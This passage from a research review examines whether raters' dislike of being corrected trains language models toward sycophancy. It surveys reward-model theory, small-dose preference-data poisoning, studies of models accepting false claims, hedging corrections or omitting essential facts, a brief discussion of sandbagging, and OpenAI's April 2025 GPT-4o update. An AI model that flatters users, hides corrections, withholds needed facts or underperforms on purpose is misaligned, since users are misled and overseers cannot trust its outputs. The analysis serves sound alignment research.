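where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of the starting model's answers that agree and don't agree, and m₁ and m₀ are the average multipliers in those two groups. If the starting model nearly always corrects the myth, p₁ is close to zero and training has little to work with. A model that accepts the myth 2% of the time would do so 3% of the time at β = 5 and 13% at β = 20. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model's confidence in its own knowledge protects it in this way, though the second figure suggests that the protection weakens under strong pressure.

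The averages m₁ and m₀ also depend heavily on exceptional answers. Suppose that every answer accepting the myth has a reward of 1, while 19 corrections in 20 have a reward of 0 and the twentieth, a superb one, has a reward of 2. If the model initially agrees with the myth half the time, mild training at β = 1 raises agreement to 67%. Strong training at β = 5 instead cuts it to 12%, because the superb correction's multiplier then outweighs everything else. The paper's appendix has a general version of this example. The reverse could happen if a few versions of the myth were unusually persuasive. So neither the average reward nor the effect of mild training reliably predicts the effect of strong training.

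### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Under mild training the mathematics is simpler, because exp(β × r) is close to 1 + β × r. The change in agreement is then approximately

β × p₁ × p₀ × Δ

where Δ, the mean reward gap, is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting ones. In the glass example Δ is 0.1, and at β = 1 the formula gives a rise of 2.5 percentage points, which is almost exactly right. At β = 20 it gives 50 points, when the true rise is 38.

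To find out where a gap comes from, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. When a rater compares two corrections, the choice can show which correction is better but not whether correcting people is a good idea. For each mixed pair, let P be the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. The mixed-pair bias statistic is

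bias(x) = average of log(P / (1 − P))

where the average covers all the mixed pairs that the starting model could produce for prompt x. If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, this statistic has the same sign as the mean reward gap, and the proof shows that the two are in fact equal. In the glass example, log(0.525 / 0.475) is 0.1, the same as A's lead in reward.

The statistic measures the net effect of everything that influences raters' choices. Here it is the exposure penalty of 0.4 minus B's quality advantage of 0.3. If raters instead favored A by 0.4 points because they believed the myth, the model would learn the same thing. So a positive statistic doesn't prove that there is an exposure penalty, and a negative one doesn't rule it out, since good corrections can win despite the penalty.

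Win rates can also be misleading. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because the agreeing answer there is absurd. They win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning is about −0.09, so mild training would reduce agreement. A reward model would therefore not necessarily learn to favour wrongly agreeing answers, even though they won slightly more than half the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

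Real choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so another theorem allows for error:

Δ ≥ bias(x) − ε / (δ × (1 − δ))

Here ε is the average difference, across mixed pairs, between raters' actual probabilities and those the reward model implies. All these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they range from 10% to 90% and ε is 1 percentage point, the last term is 0.11. That is slightly larger than the bias of 0.1 in the glass example, so the theorem couldn't guarantee that the reward model would favour A. The theorem describes the worst case, and the reward model might well learn the bias anyway, but its errors can outweigh a slight bias.

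### Random errors and shared biases

So far every rater has had the same penalty. Suppose instead that a quarter of raters find corrections very uncomfortable and take 2 points off B, while the rest take nothing off. The sensitive raters prefer A about 85% of the time and the others about 43% of the time. Together they prefer A

0.25 × 85% + 0.75 × 43% ≈ 53% of the time

Although three-quarters of the raters favour the correction, the pooled data favours the myth. A reward model trained only on the pooled choices would score A higher by about 0.12, slightly more than when every rater had a penalty of 0.4. At β = 20, the model would accept the myth 92% of the time. A survey could accurately show that most raters don't mind being corrected without revealing the bias in the pooled data.

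Under the Bradley–Terry model, random errors that are equally likely in either direction can shrink an answer's lead but, unlike a bias, cannot reverse it. Suppose that half the raters take 2 points off B for no particular reason and the other half add 2 points. B's share falls from 57% to 53%, so its lead is harder to see, but B still leads.

Collecting more data reduces chance variation too. With 100 raters, the share who prefer A will typically be about 5 percentage points from the true figure, and with 10,000 it will be about half a point. But if a quarter of raters are sensitive to correction, more data only makes the developer more certain that people prefer A. Taking a majority vote among five randomly chosen raters would increase the bias, raising A's share from 53% to 56%.

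The bias can be temporary, as long as the errors lean the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar reasoning to shifts in the raters' state. An exposure penalty would lean one way by definition, because it only lowers the ratings of corrections that make raters feel foolish. Some people enjoy learning that they were wrong, and their choices would offset part of the penalty.

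### Testing real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement in practice, using questions that Sharma and colleagues had adapted from tests of factual knowledge to measure sycophancy. In some, the user suggests an answer. For example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges the model's first answer.

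For each prompt, a model generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three publicly available reward models then scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers meant to support the user had the higher average score. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer.

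The reward models therefore favoured the correction on most prompts. A reward model with no bias towards agreement that couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones would favour agreement about half the time by chance. That inability alone could therefore explain the 30–40% of prompts where the models favoured agreement. The result shows that many prompts meet the condition for agreement to grow, but not that raters' discomfort, or any other preference for agreement, is responsible.

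Style could also have affected the scores. The instructions to support the user may have produced warmer or more confident answers, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone. The largest reward model had about 7 billion parameters. The ones that companies use are often much bigger, and might give a lower score to an answer that says muscle turns into fat.

The second test was whether a reward model's preference for agreement would change behaviour. For this the researchers used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Another of their theorems gives the resulting change in agreement:

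N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Best-of-N chooses an answer only if none of the other N − 1 scores higher, which happens with probability U^(N−1). Only the order of the scores matters. If every A answer scored 0.1 higher than every B answer, best-of-N would choose A whenever it appeared, which is 75% of the time with two draws and 94% with four. Real scores vary and overlap, so the effect is usually more gradual.

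Shapira and colleagues divided the prompts into those where the reward model scored agreement higher and those where it scored correction higher. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often in the first group and less often in the second, as the theory predicts. They also compared an existing model before and after PPO training and found that it was more sycophantic overall afterwards.

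The best-of-N result is less surprising than it sounds, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. But it sorted the prompts using answers that one model wrote under instructions, and it selected from answers that a different model wrote freely. Its preference carried over to the second set of answers, which might not have happened if the preference had depended on quirks of the instructed ones. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing agreement, but they did not test the penalty.

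### When the person who asked also judges

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons raters might prefer agreement to truth. A rater may choose the answer that seems kinder to the user, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may share the belief and prefer the answer that matches it, which the paper calls self-agreement.

If raters strongly favour answers that match their own beliefs, the bias should be greatest when they also wrote the prompt. Someone who asks how fast old glass flows almost certainly believes that it flows, but an independent rater may know that it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but did not test, that reward models and the models trained with them become more sycophantic when prompt writers judge the answers than when independent raters do.

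The same population, with the same reactions, could produce very different models depending on who judges the answers. Suppose that 30% of people believe the glass myth, and that only they take 0.4 points off the correction. If believers ask the question and judge the answers themselves, they prefer A 52.5% of the time. If randomly chosen people judge instead, they prefer A 46% of the time. Suppose also that a model starts out evenly split between the two answers. After training at β = 20, it would accept the myth 88% of the time if trained on the believers' ratings, but only 3% of the time if trained on the randomly chosen people's ratings.

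The conjecture matters here because the exposure penalty should also be stronger when raters judge corrections of their own mistakes. If author-coupled labelling produced more sycophantic models, the cause could be self-agreement, which is an honest mistake, or raters' discomfort at having their mistakes exposed. If it made no difference, that would count against both explanations.

Existing data provides at most a hint. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, in which more than 3,600 paid raters judged answers to prompts. The first prompt in a conversation was either ready-made or written by the rater, and the rater wrote all later ones. Yet agreeable answers had a much smaller advantage in this dataset than in Chatbot Arena, where visitors also judge answers to their own prompts. Writing the prompt is evidently not enough to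 create a strong preference for agreement.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the two groups may see their task differently. Arena's voters may pick whatever they like, while Community Alignment's raters may pay more attention to the values an answer expresses. Since the same people judged both kinds of prompt in Community Alignment, comparing their judgments across the two kinds would test the conjecture more fairly than comparing one dataset with another.

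### Reward models that exaggerate

In the calculations so far, the reward model learns what raters prefer and training amplifies those preferences. But reward models can also acquire preferences that people don't have. A model trained with such a reward model might avoid correcting users even if no rater ever objected to a correction.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each one to contain more of that feature. The model then rewrote the answer again without the feature, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair, and so did four reward models, all trained on the same preference dataset.

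The reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of the human judges on 39.4% of pairs. On average, the presence of a feature correlated positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36) but slightly negatively with people's (−0.12).

The training data may partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Jargon may have been more common in answers that were good for other reasons. A reward model can learn to reward the jargon itself, and then score an answer higher for containing it even when the answer is otherwise no better.

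Of the five features, jargon is the closest to a display of superior knowledge. If people dislike answers that make them feel out of their depth, reward models should have learned to avoid technical language, but these models had learned to favour it. This is evidence against the idea that resentment of clever answers trains models to give less knowledgeable answers than they could, but it is weak because people may have disliked the jargon simply for being hard to read.

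Sycophancy was an exception to the general pattern. The reward models chose the sycophantic answer about as often as people did, though often in different pairs. Chatbot judges chose it about 75–85% of the time, and people about 50%. A developer who replaced human raters with chatbots could therefore get a more sycophantic model, even though chatbots have no pride to hurt. However, the experiment didn't test factual corrections. The questions expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy, and the sycophantic answers contained a lot of praise.

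Others have found similar exaggeration. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer answers in the data. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a theoretical account that models the reward as a weighted average of an answer's true acceptability and a spurious feature that raters happened to favor. In one of its examples, RLHF makes answers less acceptable even though the reward predicted raters' choices well.

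### How little biased data it takes

Zhang and colleagues measured how many biased comparisons it takes to bias a reward model. They started with a preference dataset of up to 71,600 pairs and removed every answer that contained bold text or lists. Then they added a few pairs in which the two answers differed only in formatting and the formatted one always won. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 other pairs that also differed only in formatting.

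| Biased pairs added | How often the reward model preferred bold text | How often it preferred lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.7% | 88% | 77.5% |

The 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. Language models trained with biased reward models used more bold text and lists. PPO and repeated rounds of direct preference optimization, in which the model keeps producing new answers for the reward model to score, increased the bias more than a single round did.

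A few hundred offended raters would probably do less damage than the biased pairs did with bold text, because their choices would be mixed with much more evidence about corrections. Zhang and colleagues had removed all the other evidence about formatting, so nothing offset the biased pairs. In the preference datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, by contrast, about 13–20% of comparisons involving a user's claim had one answer that wrongly agreed with the user and one that did not.

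Bold text is also easy for a reward model to detect, whereas recognising that an answer corrects a false belief requires some understanding of the question and the facts. A reward model might learn to penalise a simpler feature that often accompanies corrections, such as the word "actually". The language model could then lower its penalty by dropping the word while still correcting people. Or the language model could learn to avoid disagreement in general, even when users have made no mistake. The small-dose result is best read as showing how vulnerable a reward model is when it has little other evidence, as may be the case for corrections on obscure subjects.

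### How much preference training adds

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked a bias as it grew during training, although their judge was a language model rather than a person. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus wrote grading criteria for each value without being told that the experiment was about sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

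The researchers trained copies of a small Llama model on these criteria, and other copies on criteria that favoured the opposite of each value. After 10 steps of training, the first group wrongly agreed with users 0.3 percentage points more often than the second. The difference grew with training, as the theory predicts, reaching 1.1 points after 250 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. The effect was still modest, even though the researchers had chosen the values for their bias. When they chose 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions.

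Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) question in *Don't Blame The Preferences* whether preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three families of open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) whose developers had released a copy of the model from each stage of training. Three tests measured whether the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions and protected users' self-image.

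Models that had learned only from text and example answers already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The test closest to correcting a factual mistake measured how often models abandoned a correct answer. On that test, preference training raised OLMo 3's score from 60.5% to 63.8%, but lowered SmolLM3's from 53.4% to 48.0% and Tülu 3's from 50.9% to 45.1%.

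These results don't contradict the theory of Shapira and colleagues, which allows preference training to reduce sycophancy when corrections have higher rewards. The theory also predicts little change when a model already behaves the same way nearly all the time. SmolLM3 echoed users' opinions 91.8% of the time before preference training, so there was little room for an increase. The preference data did contain some bias. Yang and colleagues identified an internal activity pattern in each model that they associated with sycophancy, and in all three model families the chosen answers activated it more strongly than the rejected ones.

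The findings make it harder to attribute a model's sycophancy to its raters, but the models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues also note that a sizable portion of the example answers used to train them came from larger models that had already been through preference training. If raters' discomfort had made those larger models less likely to correct people, a smaller model could have learned the same tendency from their answers before its own developers collected any ratings.

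## Effects on a model's honesty and on how much ability it shows

An exposure penalty would reward any habit that spares raters' feelings without lowering quality much. A model answering the window glass question could accept the user's mistake, correct it so gently that the user doesn't notice, leave out knowledge that the user lacks, or adjust its candour to how expert the user seems. Soft correction probably lowers quality the least, because the answer stays accurate and a rater who knows the truth can still reward that accuracy.

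Researchers have found versions of all four habits in models from 2025 and 2026. Each could have causes unrelated to anyone's pride, and none of the tests traced a habit to the ratings a model learned from.

### Accepting the user's mistake

A model with this habit would give something like answer A: "Extremely slowly, which is why old panes are thicker at the bottom."

The question assumes that glass flows, and models handle false claims worse when a question assumes them. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested open models on false claims at five levels of presupposition. With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-OSS 20B was 78.8% accurate at the lowest level and 29.6% at the highest. With reasoning before its answers, Qwen 3 32B fell from 78.9% to 52.9%.

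Models also correct fewer false claims when the claims appear inside a task. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, presented 300 false claims to eight models, first alone and then inside a routine task, such as a request for a piece of writing. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they appeared alone but only 10.0% inside a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 99.0% to 68.3%. The researchers tried up to ten versions of each task and seem to have counted a claim as uncorrected if a model went along with it in any version, so the correction rate for a single request would probably be higher. The tasks also discouraged unrequested comments, so a model asked for only a museum label about flowing glass may leave the false claim uncorrected because it is following instructions.

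Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested whether models abandon high-confidence answers. They asked GPT-5.4 each multiple-choice question 50 times to measure how much its answers varied, then let it choose an answer and suggested a wrong alternative. When all 50 answers had agreed, it still switched 5.5–16.6% of the time, depending on the subject. When they had varied, it switched 16.3–29.9% of the time. Guo and colleagues call the switches on questions with unanimous answers pure sycophancy. But the message in their main experiment only asked the model to consider another option and didn't say that anyone believed it, so the model could not have been deferring to a stated belief.

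*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tests more directly whether models agree in order to please. The study took questions that Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 could answer correctly, and added a statement supporting a plausible wrong answer. The models often adopted the wrong answer when the user believed it, but did so far more often when an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, supported it. When the user and such a source supported different wrong answers, the models that changed their answers mostly adopted the source's.

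The researchers then told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's mistaken belief had about the same effect in both cases. This counts against the idea that the models had the correct answer but changed it to please a user who would see it.

It doesn't rule out the training data as a cause, though. If raters had rewarded agreement for long enough, a model might agree with a stated belief out of habit wherever one appeared, even with no user to please. The models also followed an unsupported claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. Raters could have taught them that difference, either out of discomfort or because they shared the users' beliefs.

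### Correcting so softly that the user misses it

A soft correction of the window glass myth might begin: "What a perceptive question! Many people have noticed that old panes are thicker at the bottom, and glass is a fascinating amorphous material. Whether it flows at room temperature is more nuanced than the traditional account suggests, and glassmaking methods also played a role." This contains the truth, but so vaguely that a user who believes the myth could read it and keep believing it.

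*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) measured how often models write like this. The researchers turned exam questions into false statements and gave them to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in five languages. In some prompts a student wanted search terms or study resources related to the statement, and in others a professor wanted academic papers. The models pushed back in 65.3% of their answers to these requests, but typically fewer than half of those answers said plainly that the statement was wrong. The rest hedged, for example by calling it an oversimplification. The models mixed pushback with praise or confirmation of the false statement in 29.4% of all answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 60.1% of its answers. The average answer was 47 lines long, and the pushback took up two or three of them.

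The researchers then tested whether readers noticed by asking 300 speakers of English, German and Chinese to rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's answer. English speakers rated the statement inaccurate 28.7% of the time after an answer with only indirect pushback, and 46.7% of the time after an explicit refutation. The German results were similar. Among Chinese speakers, however, only answers that first affirmed the statement and then pushed back indirectly significantly changed beliefs, so a soft correction may work better for some readers than for others.

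An exposure penalty would lead raters to reward soft corrections, but so would ordinary politeness. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, models used indirect pushback most in Hindi and Yoruba, and the researchers suggest that this reflects conventions of indirect speech in some cultures. A model could learn such conventions from its pretraining text, before any rater judged its answers. Uncertainty about the facts is a less complete explanation, because the same models refuted the statements outright more often when the user simply asked whether they were true. The paper did not measure whether people rated the softer answers higher, as they would if there were an exposure penalty.

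### Leaving out what the user doesn't know

A model could also correct the user while showing as little superior knowledge as possible: "Not at any speed you'd notice. Old panes are uneven because of how people made them." This answer is accurate and short, but it leaves out the spun discs of molten glass and why glass is rigid, either of which might have made the user feel out of their depth.

Many users would prefer that answer for good reasons, so a missing explanation is weak evidence. Leaving out facts that the user needs is stronger evidence. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) wrote 100 everyday scenarios with the help of AI models, each with two or three facts that a good answer must contain. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator during a storm, and the answer must warn about carbon monoxide. Cahyono kept each scenario the same and changed what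 the model knew about the user. The table gives the share of answers that left out at least one essential fact.

| Model | No stated preference | Note: "Prefers short, simple answers" | User had complained about long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 22% |

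When a model left out an essential fact because of the note, it usually gave the user no hint that anything was missing. Across several kinds of note about the user, answers missed an essential fact 14 percentage points more often than without such a note, mostly because they were shorter. When Cahyono compared answers of the same length, the difference was only 3 points. Short answers could still include the essential fact, as one 23-word answer did when it told the user to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house.

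Some of the notes described the user's feelings instead of asking for short answers. In these notes, the user was "not good with numbers" and became anxious and overwhelmed by detailed information about health or money. Compared with irrelevant notes, they raised the share of answers with missing facts by 7 to 12 percentage points in three of the five models. When DeepSeek's notes described an anxious user, its written reasoning included a decision to leave out specific information for the user's sake in 61–78% of cases, compared with 1% when the notes had no such description.

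So a model can withhold important knowledge to protect someone's feelings. But the model had learned about those feelings from the notes, and a user who is overwhelmed by detail has practically asked for less of it. The experiment doesn't show that models assume, without being told, that people dislike learning how much they don't know.

### Adjusting candour to the user's expertise

The exposure penalty should affect experts and novices differently. A correction is more threatening to an expert, because unrequested help is more threatening when the task matters to a person's identity. A novice is more likely to feel outclassed by a display of knowledge. If both believed that the glass in old windows flows, a model might therefore soften its correction to a professor of materials science ("Your observation about old panes has prompted a good deal of discussion") and correct a pastry chef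 directly but with little explanation ("It doesn't flow. That's a myth.").

Early work focused on a simpler worry, that models give worse answers to people who seem less educated. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) found that every model they tested did somewhat worse for users with less education or weaker English, and that Claude withheld information from less educated users more often. Citing a 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues, they suggest that training on human preferences may inadvertently reward less accurate answers to such users. The models they tested are now well out of date.

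More recent models can give experts less basic information than novices. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) put questions about quitting smoking to six models in the voices of 12 imaginary users and counted how many of seven basic kinds of information each answer contained. Five of the six models gave self-described experts fewer kinds than novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave novices an average of 4.17 and experts 2.74. GPT-5.5 was the exception, giving novices 4.72 and experts 4.92. The models most likely left out the basics because a pulmonologist would already know them. But the imaginary experts also had different jobs and smoking histories from the novices, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

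The same models did withhold some information from younger users. GPT-5.5 mentioned prescription medicines in 22% of its answers to 16-year-olds and 88% of its answers to 40-year-olds. Regulators have not approved these medicines for adolescents, which explains the difference better than tact does. Tailoring answers to the user can be sensible in other cases too. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), 41 models answering mental health questions recommended consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, but in only 66% of answers to clinicians.

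Tests of how models treat an expert's errors fit the exposure penalty better. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, models tended to explicitly refute students more often than they refuted professors. In *ROUNDS* (2026), seven models worked through medical cases and then received advice naming a wrong diagnosis. On one set of cases, their final diagnosis was right 61.0% of the time when the advice came from a layperson and 34.1% when it came from a clinician. The wording of the advice also differed, but when a test of GPT-5-mini changed only the description of the adviser, the model was still right more often with the layperson (71.8%) than with the clinician (64.9%).

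Models might defer to experts to spare their pride, or because experts are usually right. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) compared a user who claimed to be an expert with an unnamed "verified source", both supporting the same wrong answer. Most of the eight models followed the source more often than the user, which fits the second explanation better because a source has no pride to spare. Neither made Gemini 3.1 Pro more likely to give the wrong answer.

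A claim of expertise does not always matter either. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with users' wrong opinions 63.7% of the time on average, and that describing the user as beginner, intermediate or advanced changed this rate by no more than 4.4 percentage points for any model. If models had learned to protect experts in particular, the difference should have been clearer.

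Models can at least tailor their answers in this way. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) studied small open models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families and found a pattern of internal activity that tracks how expert the user seems. Strengthening the pattern made the models' answers more complex, and weakening it made them simpler. Training could teach a model to use such a pattern if raters with different levels of expertise reacted differently to the same answer. However, Fuentes and Mueller measured reading level rather than accuracy or candour, and a simpler answer can be just as honest.

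### A modest style is not deliberate underperformance

A model that has learned to write "I may be mistaken, but I don't think glass flows at room temperature" has a modest style, but it still gives the right answer, and a follow-up question will bring out the rest of what it knows. This differs from deliberate underperformance, which AI safety researchers often call sandbagging. A sandbagging model gives a worse answer than it could, for example to make its developers underestimate it.

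An exposure penalty could make a model's style modest simply because raters chose modest answers a little more often. The same process could make a model repeat the glass myth, which is worse than modesty. Neither result requires the model to plan to look less able.

None of the experiments described here tests for deliberate underperformance, even where the name suggests it. The "targeted underperformance" that Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe is a gap in a model's measured performance between groups of users. *Knowing but Not Correcting* comes closer. Chen, Lin and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B's internal activity at a false claim was nearly identical whether or not the model went on to correct it, which suggests that the model had the relevant knowledge even when it didn't use it. But the model readily corrected the same claims when they were presented on their own, which makes it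 less likely that it was hiding an ability.

DeepSeek's reasoning stated its decisions to leave facts out, so in that sense they were deliberate. It left the facts out to suit an anxious user, not to seem weak. Sandbagging would be no better evidence of an exposure penalty, because a model that failed a test on purpose might be trying to avoid restrictions or retraining and have learned nothing from raters' embarrassment.

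### The reward for showing off

Raters can also push models to overstate their ability. A rater who can't tell whether an answer is right has to judge it by other signs, such as how confident it sounds and how much detail it contains. This would reward a model for sounding like an expert even when it isn't one.

Two papers from 2024 made this worry prominent. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, by Hosking and colleagues, found that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* found that RLHF could make a model better at persuading people that its wrong answers were right.

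*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what people say they want with what they reward. It uses the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people first said how much various qualities of an AI's answers mattered to them and then rated answers from 21 models. Helpfulness and factual accuracy scored highest for importance, averaging 90 and 89 out of 100. But the ratings of the answers were at least as closely associated with length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey hadn't mentioned, as with the text features the researchers used to represent the surveyed qualities.

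The comparison favours length because a program can count words much more reliably than it can measure whether a text is factual, so the result doesn't mean that people care more about formatting than about truth. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu used other people's impressions of each model instead of a program's measurements, the ratings matched people's stated priorities better. The data also dates from late 2023, and about 61% of the conversations were about values or controversial topics, where expertise may count for less.

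People also don't necessarily prefer the advice that helps them most. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), participants used AI advice in several rhetorical styles to judge whether 40 claims were true. The style they liked best did not reliably improve their accuracy, and they ranked the style that improved it most only in the middle. A model trained on those preferences would learn to give advice that people enjoyed, which might be showy or modest.

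### Which pressure should win

The two pressures can be put on the same scale. Suppose that answer B, the correction, deserves a lead of 1 point on quality. A confident, detailed manner earns an extra 0.4 points for whichever answer has it, and a rater who believes the myth takes 0.5 points off B for exposing the mistake. The last two numbers are invented, since nobody has measured either effect on this scale. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the share of raters who choose B:

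| | Rater believes the myth | Rater has no stake |
|---|---|---|
| B is the more confident and detailed answer | 71% | 80% |
| A is the more confident and detailed answer | 52.5% | 65% |

If raters have no opinion on a subject, an answer can't expose them as mistaken. Someone who asks how to value a house for inheritance tax wants an expert and is unlikely to resent getting one. They may also be unable to judge the quality of the answer, in which case its manner influences them even more. If they saw no difference in quality between two answers, they would choose the more confident and detailed one about 60% of the time, whether or not it was right. On subjects like this, raters will therefore probably prefer answers that show off.

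The exposure penalty is most likely to appear when raters hold the mistaken belief themselves, care about being right, and know enough to suspect that the correction is sound. A physicist who has taught for 20 years that glass flows meets all three conditions. Such a rater also has less need to judge quality by length or confidence, so these do less to raise the correction's rating.

The outcome is harder to predict for most corrections, because a confident one such as "No, that's a myth" is both more convincing and more embarrassing to read than a hedge. An explanation may give the rater a reason to change their mind, but a long one may feel like a lecture.

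When an answer accepts the rater's mistake, the two pressures no longer compete. A confident, detailed account of how gravity thickens old panes earns the reward for expertise without showing that the rater is wrong. In the table, B's share falls to its lowest, 52.5%, with this combination. A model trained on many such choices could display its knowledge freely when the user has no opinion, and use the same fluency to defend the user's opinion when the user has one.

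The answers in *Pushback in a Haystack* weakly suggest both pressures, since they were long and technical but their corrections were confined to two or three easily missed lines. However, the users had asked for reading suggestions, which also explains why most of each answer was about something else. Either way, a model's general willingness to display knowledge is a poor guide to whether an exposure penalty exists, because answers could show more knowledge every year while corrections became rarer.

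### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user approval distorting a model's behaviour is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of the company's two accounts. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. As well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

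The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had looked at each change separately and thought it beneficial. Its early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. The model's memory of users also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

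OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The results on its standard tests were good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' response rather than hold the update back on these impressions alone. It later called this the wrong decision.

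By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

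The episode shows how user approval can mislead a developer in both training and testing. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped to train the model, and a trial based on similar signals then contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. If users like being agreed with, a trial that measures what they like will tend to favour a model that agrees too much. The testers who had doubts judged the model's behaviour by a different standard and came closer to spotting the problem.

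It is much weaker evidence about why users approved. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a test that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Neither account reports how often people clicked thumbs down on an accurate correction, or compares this with their reaction to a disagreement that exposed no mistake. People may have rewarded warmth, enjoyed the praise or sincerely believed that the model was right to take their side. OpenAI mostly describes flattery and emotional validation, which users could reward without ever having felt foolish. Because ChatGPT's users were judging answers to their own questions, some may also have marked down answers that exposed their mistakes, but the update could have gone wrong in the same way even if no user had minded being corrected.

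## Experiments that could detect the bias

An experiment could change one thing at a time, which the GPT-4o update did not. Sincere disagreement with a response is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, but researchers can largely do so by telling raters the correct answer before they choose.

### Telling raters the truth first

No published study appears to have used the following design, which has four steps.

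1. A rater answers a factual question with two options and says how sure they are. For example, are old window panes often thicker at the bottom because glass flows, or because of how people made the glass?
2. The researchers reveal the verified answer, with a reference that the rater can check, and ask which answer the rater now believes.
3. The rater reads two chatbot answers and picks the better one. Both are accurate and explain the glassmaking methods. The exposing answer also says, "You thought that glass flows, but it doesn't." The plain answer has a minor fact about glassmaking in place of that sentence.
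4. The rater fills in a questionnaire about how the exchange made them feel.

The experiment uses two accurate answers because nearly all raters who know the truth would reject one that repeated the myth. The choice between two accurate answers should be close, which is when a small penalty is easiest to detect.

Raters might still prefer the plain answer for a reason other than discomfort, such as the extra fact it contains. To account for this, the researchers can randomly assign raters who got the question wrong to see an exposing answer that reads either "You thought that glass flows" or "Sam thought that glass flows", where Sam is an earlier participant. If 52% choose the exposing answer when the mistake is Sam's and 47% choose it when the mistake is their own, the estimated penalty for exposing a rater's own mistake is 5 percentage points.

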